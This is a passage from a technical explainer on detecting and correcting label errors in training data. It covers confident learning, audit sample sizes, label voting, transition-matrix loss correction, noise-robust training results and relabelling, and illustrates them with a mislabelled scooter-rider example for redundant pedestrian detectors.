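4. Count the examples by recorded label and assigned class, and rescale the counts so that each recorded label has its true total. The result estimates how many examples of each class carry each wrong label.
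5. Remove the examples whose assigned class differs from their label, and train again with more weight on the classes that lost examples.

The separate thresholds matter because networks are more confident about some classes than others. Suppose the thresholds are 0.85 for "pedestrian", 0.60 for "cyclist" and 0.93 for "background":

| Patch | Recorded label | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Background | Result |
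|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| man in grey coat | background | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.07 | flagged, correctly |
| blurred pedestrian | pedestrian | 0.66 | 0.04 | 0.30 | not counted |
| scooter rider | background | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.95 | kept, wrongly |
| scooter rider | pedestrian | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.95 | flagged, wrongly |

In the last two rows, about 2,000 of the 2,100 scooter riders have the wrong label and about 100 have the right one. Confident learning keeps the 2,000 and removes the 100. This is worse than only missing the errors, because the "cleaned" dataset contains no correctly labeled rider.

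This happens because the method assumes class-conditional noise. Northcutt and colleagues proved that it finds every label error if the probabilities match the noise rates of each true class and each label is more probable for its own class than for any other. They also allow for certain errors in the probabilities.

That condition allows a surprising amount of error. Suppose 40% of patches show pedestrians, and annotators record 60% of these as background and 2% of background patches as pedestrians. An averaging network would classify every pedestrian as background. The confident learning thresholds are about 0.37 for "pedestrian" and 0.87 for "background", while a patch showing a pedestrian has probabilities of 0.40 for "pedestrian" and 0.60 for "background". The patch reaches only the pedestrian threshold, so confident learning assigns it correctly. The method can therefore correct a whole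 class whose most common label is wrong, provided every member of the class has the same chance of error. It can't do this for scooter riders, because ordinary pedestrians set the threshold for their class.

The table of counts is still useful for diagnosis, since it shows which classes are mislabeled as which. On ImageNet, it counted 645 missile images under the broader label "projectile". The paper also defines sparsity as the share of possible confusions that never occur. Uniform noise has a sparsity of zero, and a high value means the errors go to a few particular classes.

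Any method of this kind depends on the model disagreeing with the annotators. In their later audit of test sets, Northcutt and colleagues trace the method's mistakes to errors in the predicted probabilities. *Generalizable Error Modeling for Human Data Annotation* (2023) notes that model-based detection can be less effective where the model and the annotators misread the same inputs. The paper on individual-level language understanding adds that errors as widespread as those from a bad guideline undermine detection methods that assume a fairly clean test set.

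On cleaner data, many of the labels that confident learning flags are correct. *Wake Vision* (2024), which introduced an image dataset for very small devices, checked the flagged labels in its validation and test sets and found that only 12% to 16% were wrong, compared with about half on ImageNet. It concluded that human reviewers were still needed, and the team later paid for a crowd-sourced correction instead.

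### How many labels to check

A random audit needs no model. If a share p of the labels is wrong, the chance of drawing n correct ones in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest p that is still plausible with 95% confidence, which is roughly

p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Labels checked, no errors found | 3/n | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 45% |
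| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The bound applies to the whole population sampled, not to each subgroup within it. Suppose a dataset of 100,000 patches has only 200 scooter riders, and its only label errors are on 190 of them. A random sample of 300 patches has a 57% chance of missing all 190. The auditor would then correctly report a noise rate of at most 1% (the actual rate is 0.19%), even though the rate among scooter riders is 95%.

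The audit therefore has to draw a separate sample from each subgroup that matters. In RVL-CDIP, 300 random pages include about 19 from each category, and even if all 19 labels are correct, an error rate of up to 15% remains plausible. Bounding the error rate at 1% in every category takes 16 × 300 = 4,800 pages. Sampling by category may still be too coarse, because the "resume" category alone contains at least four kinds of page: ordinary resumes, biographical sketches for grant applications, third-person executive biographies, and business cards.

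To find the label errors that make models fail in the same way, it is often enough to check whether wrong labels outnumber right ones in each subgroup. If five labels sampled from a subgroup are all correct, a developer can be 95% confident that wrong labels are not the majority there, so they could screen a thousand subgroups by checking 5,000 labels. Listing the subgroups is harder, because someone who had thought of scooters would have put them in the guideline. Clustering the images by a network's internal features can suggest groups that nobody thought of, but only groups that the network can tell apart.

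### More data and more votes

The remedies differ mainly in how they affect shared errors. The table assumes two detectors given the same kind of training on a dataset with both random labelling mistakes and mislabelled scooter riders. The last two columns are based on the theory in earlier sections, because none of the studies below measured matching failures.

| Remedy | One detector's error | Matching failures from slips | Matching failures on riders |
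|---|---|---|---|
| more data, same labelling | falls for rare inputs | fall | unchanged |
| three votes per label | falls | fall | unchanged |
| transition matrix | falls if noise depends only on class | fall | unchanged |
| noise-robust training | falls on artificial noise, mixed on human noise | usually fall | unchanged |
| relabelling, corrected guideline | falls | fall only if it also fixes slips | disappear |

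More data helps when a model averages the labels of similar images, because random mistakes become less likely to outvote the right label. With two labels and 30% noise, going from 11 to 31 similar images per group cuts the number of groups with a wrong majority from about 78 in 1,000 to about ten. Adding images of scooter riders labeled under the old guideline only makes both detectors more confident in the wrong answer. Detectors that fit every label also keep repeating random mistakes at about the noise rate, however much data they get.

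With three votes per label and two possible labels, independent errors at a rate of 10% fall to

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%.

When all three annotators share the same errors, voting leaves the error rate at 10%. In the more realistic mixed case, where 8 of the 10 percentage points are independent errors and 2 are shared, voting lowers the rate to about 3.9%. The dataset then has far fewer errors, but shared errors make up more than half of them instead of a fifth.

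### Correcting the loss with a transition matrix

Loss correction changes the training instead of the labels. The training program multiplies the network's predicted clean class probabilities by the transition matrix before comparing them with the recorded labels. Because the annotators recorded 30% of pedestrians as background, a patch with a 60% chance of showing a pedestrian has only a 42% chance of being labeled as one. The correction in effect divides the 42% by 0.7, so the network predicts 60%. The decision boundary moves back from a true pedestrian probability of 0.714 to 0.5, and both detectors stop missing the patches in between.

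The correction does almost nothing for the scooter riders. The 2,000 errors are 5% of the 40,000 pedestrians, so the matrix gives a pedestrian a 5% chance of being labeled background. The corrected network divides a rider's recorded pedestrian probability of 5% by 0.95, which raises it only to 5.3%.

An error in the matrix can also cause models to share mistakes. If the developers estimate a rate of 45% when the true rate is 30%, and use that estimate for both detectors, both will report a pedestrian whenever the actual probability of one is at least 39%, and raise the same false alarms.

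### Does noise-robust training work on human errors?

On artificial noise, it often works well. On tissue images with 50% artificial instance-dependent noise, Ma and colleagues measured 76.3% accuracy for ordinary training, 89.6% for Co-Teaching and 88.4% for DivideMix. They then tried ten methods on three medical datasets with real label noise. DRTiD and Kaggle DR+ contain photographs of the retina, graded for damage from diabetes. CheXpert contains chest X-rays whose labels a program extracted from radiologists' reports. The table shows test accuracy at the point in training that scored best on noisy validation labels, which is how a developer without clean labels would choose:

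| Training | DRTiD | Kaggle DR+ | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 59.4% | 67.2% | 34.3% |
| SCE (modified loss) | 55.1% | 65.5% | 38.2% |
| VolMinNet (transition matrix) | 47.7% | 57.4% | 39.4% |
| Co-Teaching | 36.9% | 62.8% | 35.8% |
| DivideMix | 52.7% | 67.4% | 33.6% |
| DISC | 44.3% | 53.9% | 33.6% |
| DISC with MedSSL | 58.2% | 68.9% | 41.2% |

None of the ten methods beat ordinary training on DRTiD, where community health workers made the errors and experts supplied the clean labels. Two beat it on Kaggle DR+, by less than half a point, and six beat it on CheXpert. Ma and colleagues propose a modification, MedSSL, that sets a separate selection threshold for each class. It does better, though it still trails ordinary training slightly on DRTiD.

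Class imbalance explains part of the failure. Co-Teaching keeps the examples with the smallest loss, and correct examples of a rare class can have a larger loss than wrong examples of a common one. On DRTiD, the method failed completely on the two most severe grades. Training two redundant detectors with Co-Teaching could therefore itself cause both to fail on every severe case, whatever the labels were like.

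Results on everyday images are better. On CIFAR-100N, which has human labels, *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) reports 55.5% accuracy for ordinary training, 57.0% for loss correction with a transition matrix and 62.2% for its own loss function. These are the best test scores reached during training, so they are somewhat optimistic. *FNBench* (2025) studied federated learning, in which many devices train one model without pooling their data, and found that general-purpose methods were more robust to human label noise than most methods designed for noisy labels.

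How well a remedy works may depend partly on whether the wrong label fits the image. Islam and colleagues took noisy labels from models given damaged images, then trained networks on either the undamaged originals or the damaged images. Training on the damaged images is closer to ordinary practice, where the annotator and the network are given the same blurry photograph. With low-contrast images and 47% noise, Co-Teaching fell from 42.8% on the originals to 22.1% on the damaged images, where ordinary training reached 51.4%.

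### Relabelling under a corrected guideline

A consistently mislabelled region can only be fixed by relabelling, and for averaging channels a partial correction may achieve nothing. Of the 2,100 scooter riders, 1,995 are labelled as background. If the developers correct 900 of these labels, 52% of riders still have the wrong label and both detectors still miss every rider. The correct label becomes the majority after about 950 corrections. It is therefore better to finish correcting one group than to spread the same effort over the whole dataset.

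Larson and Leach wrote their first criteria after reading 16,000 pages and revised them while reviewing the rest, because many borderline cases turned up only then. When they retrained 13 models on the corrected data, accuracy rose by 0.9 to 2.9 points. They had also dealt with the duplicates, the identification codes and other defects, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from correcting the labels.

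The test labels need the same correction, or the repaired detector will score worse than the one it replaces.

Even a corrected guideline may contain mistakes, and both detectors will share them. If two teams each wrote their own guideline, many of their mistakes would differ, and the comparator would catch them. But the detectors would also disagree wherever the teams made different but reasonable choices. If one team filed checks under "budget" and the other under "invoice", the comparator would raise an alarm on every check.
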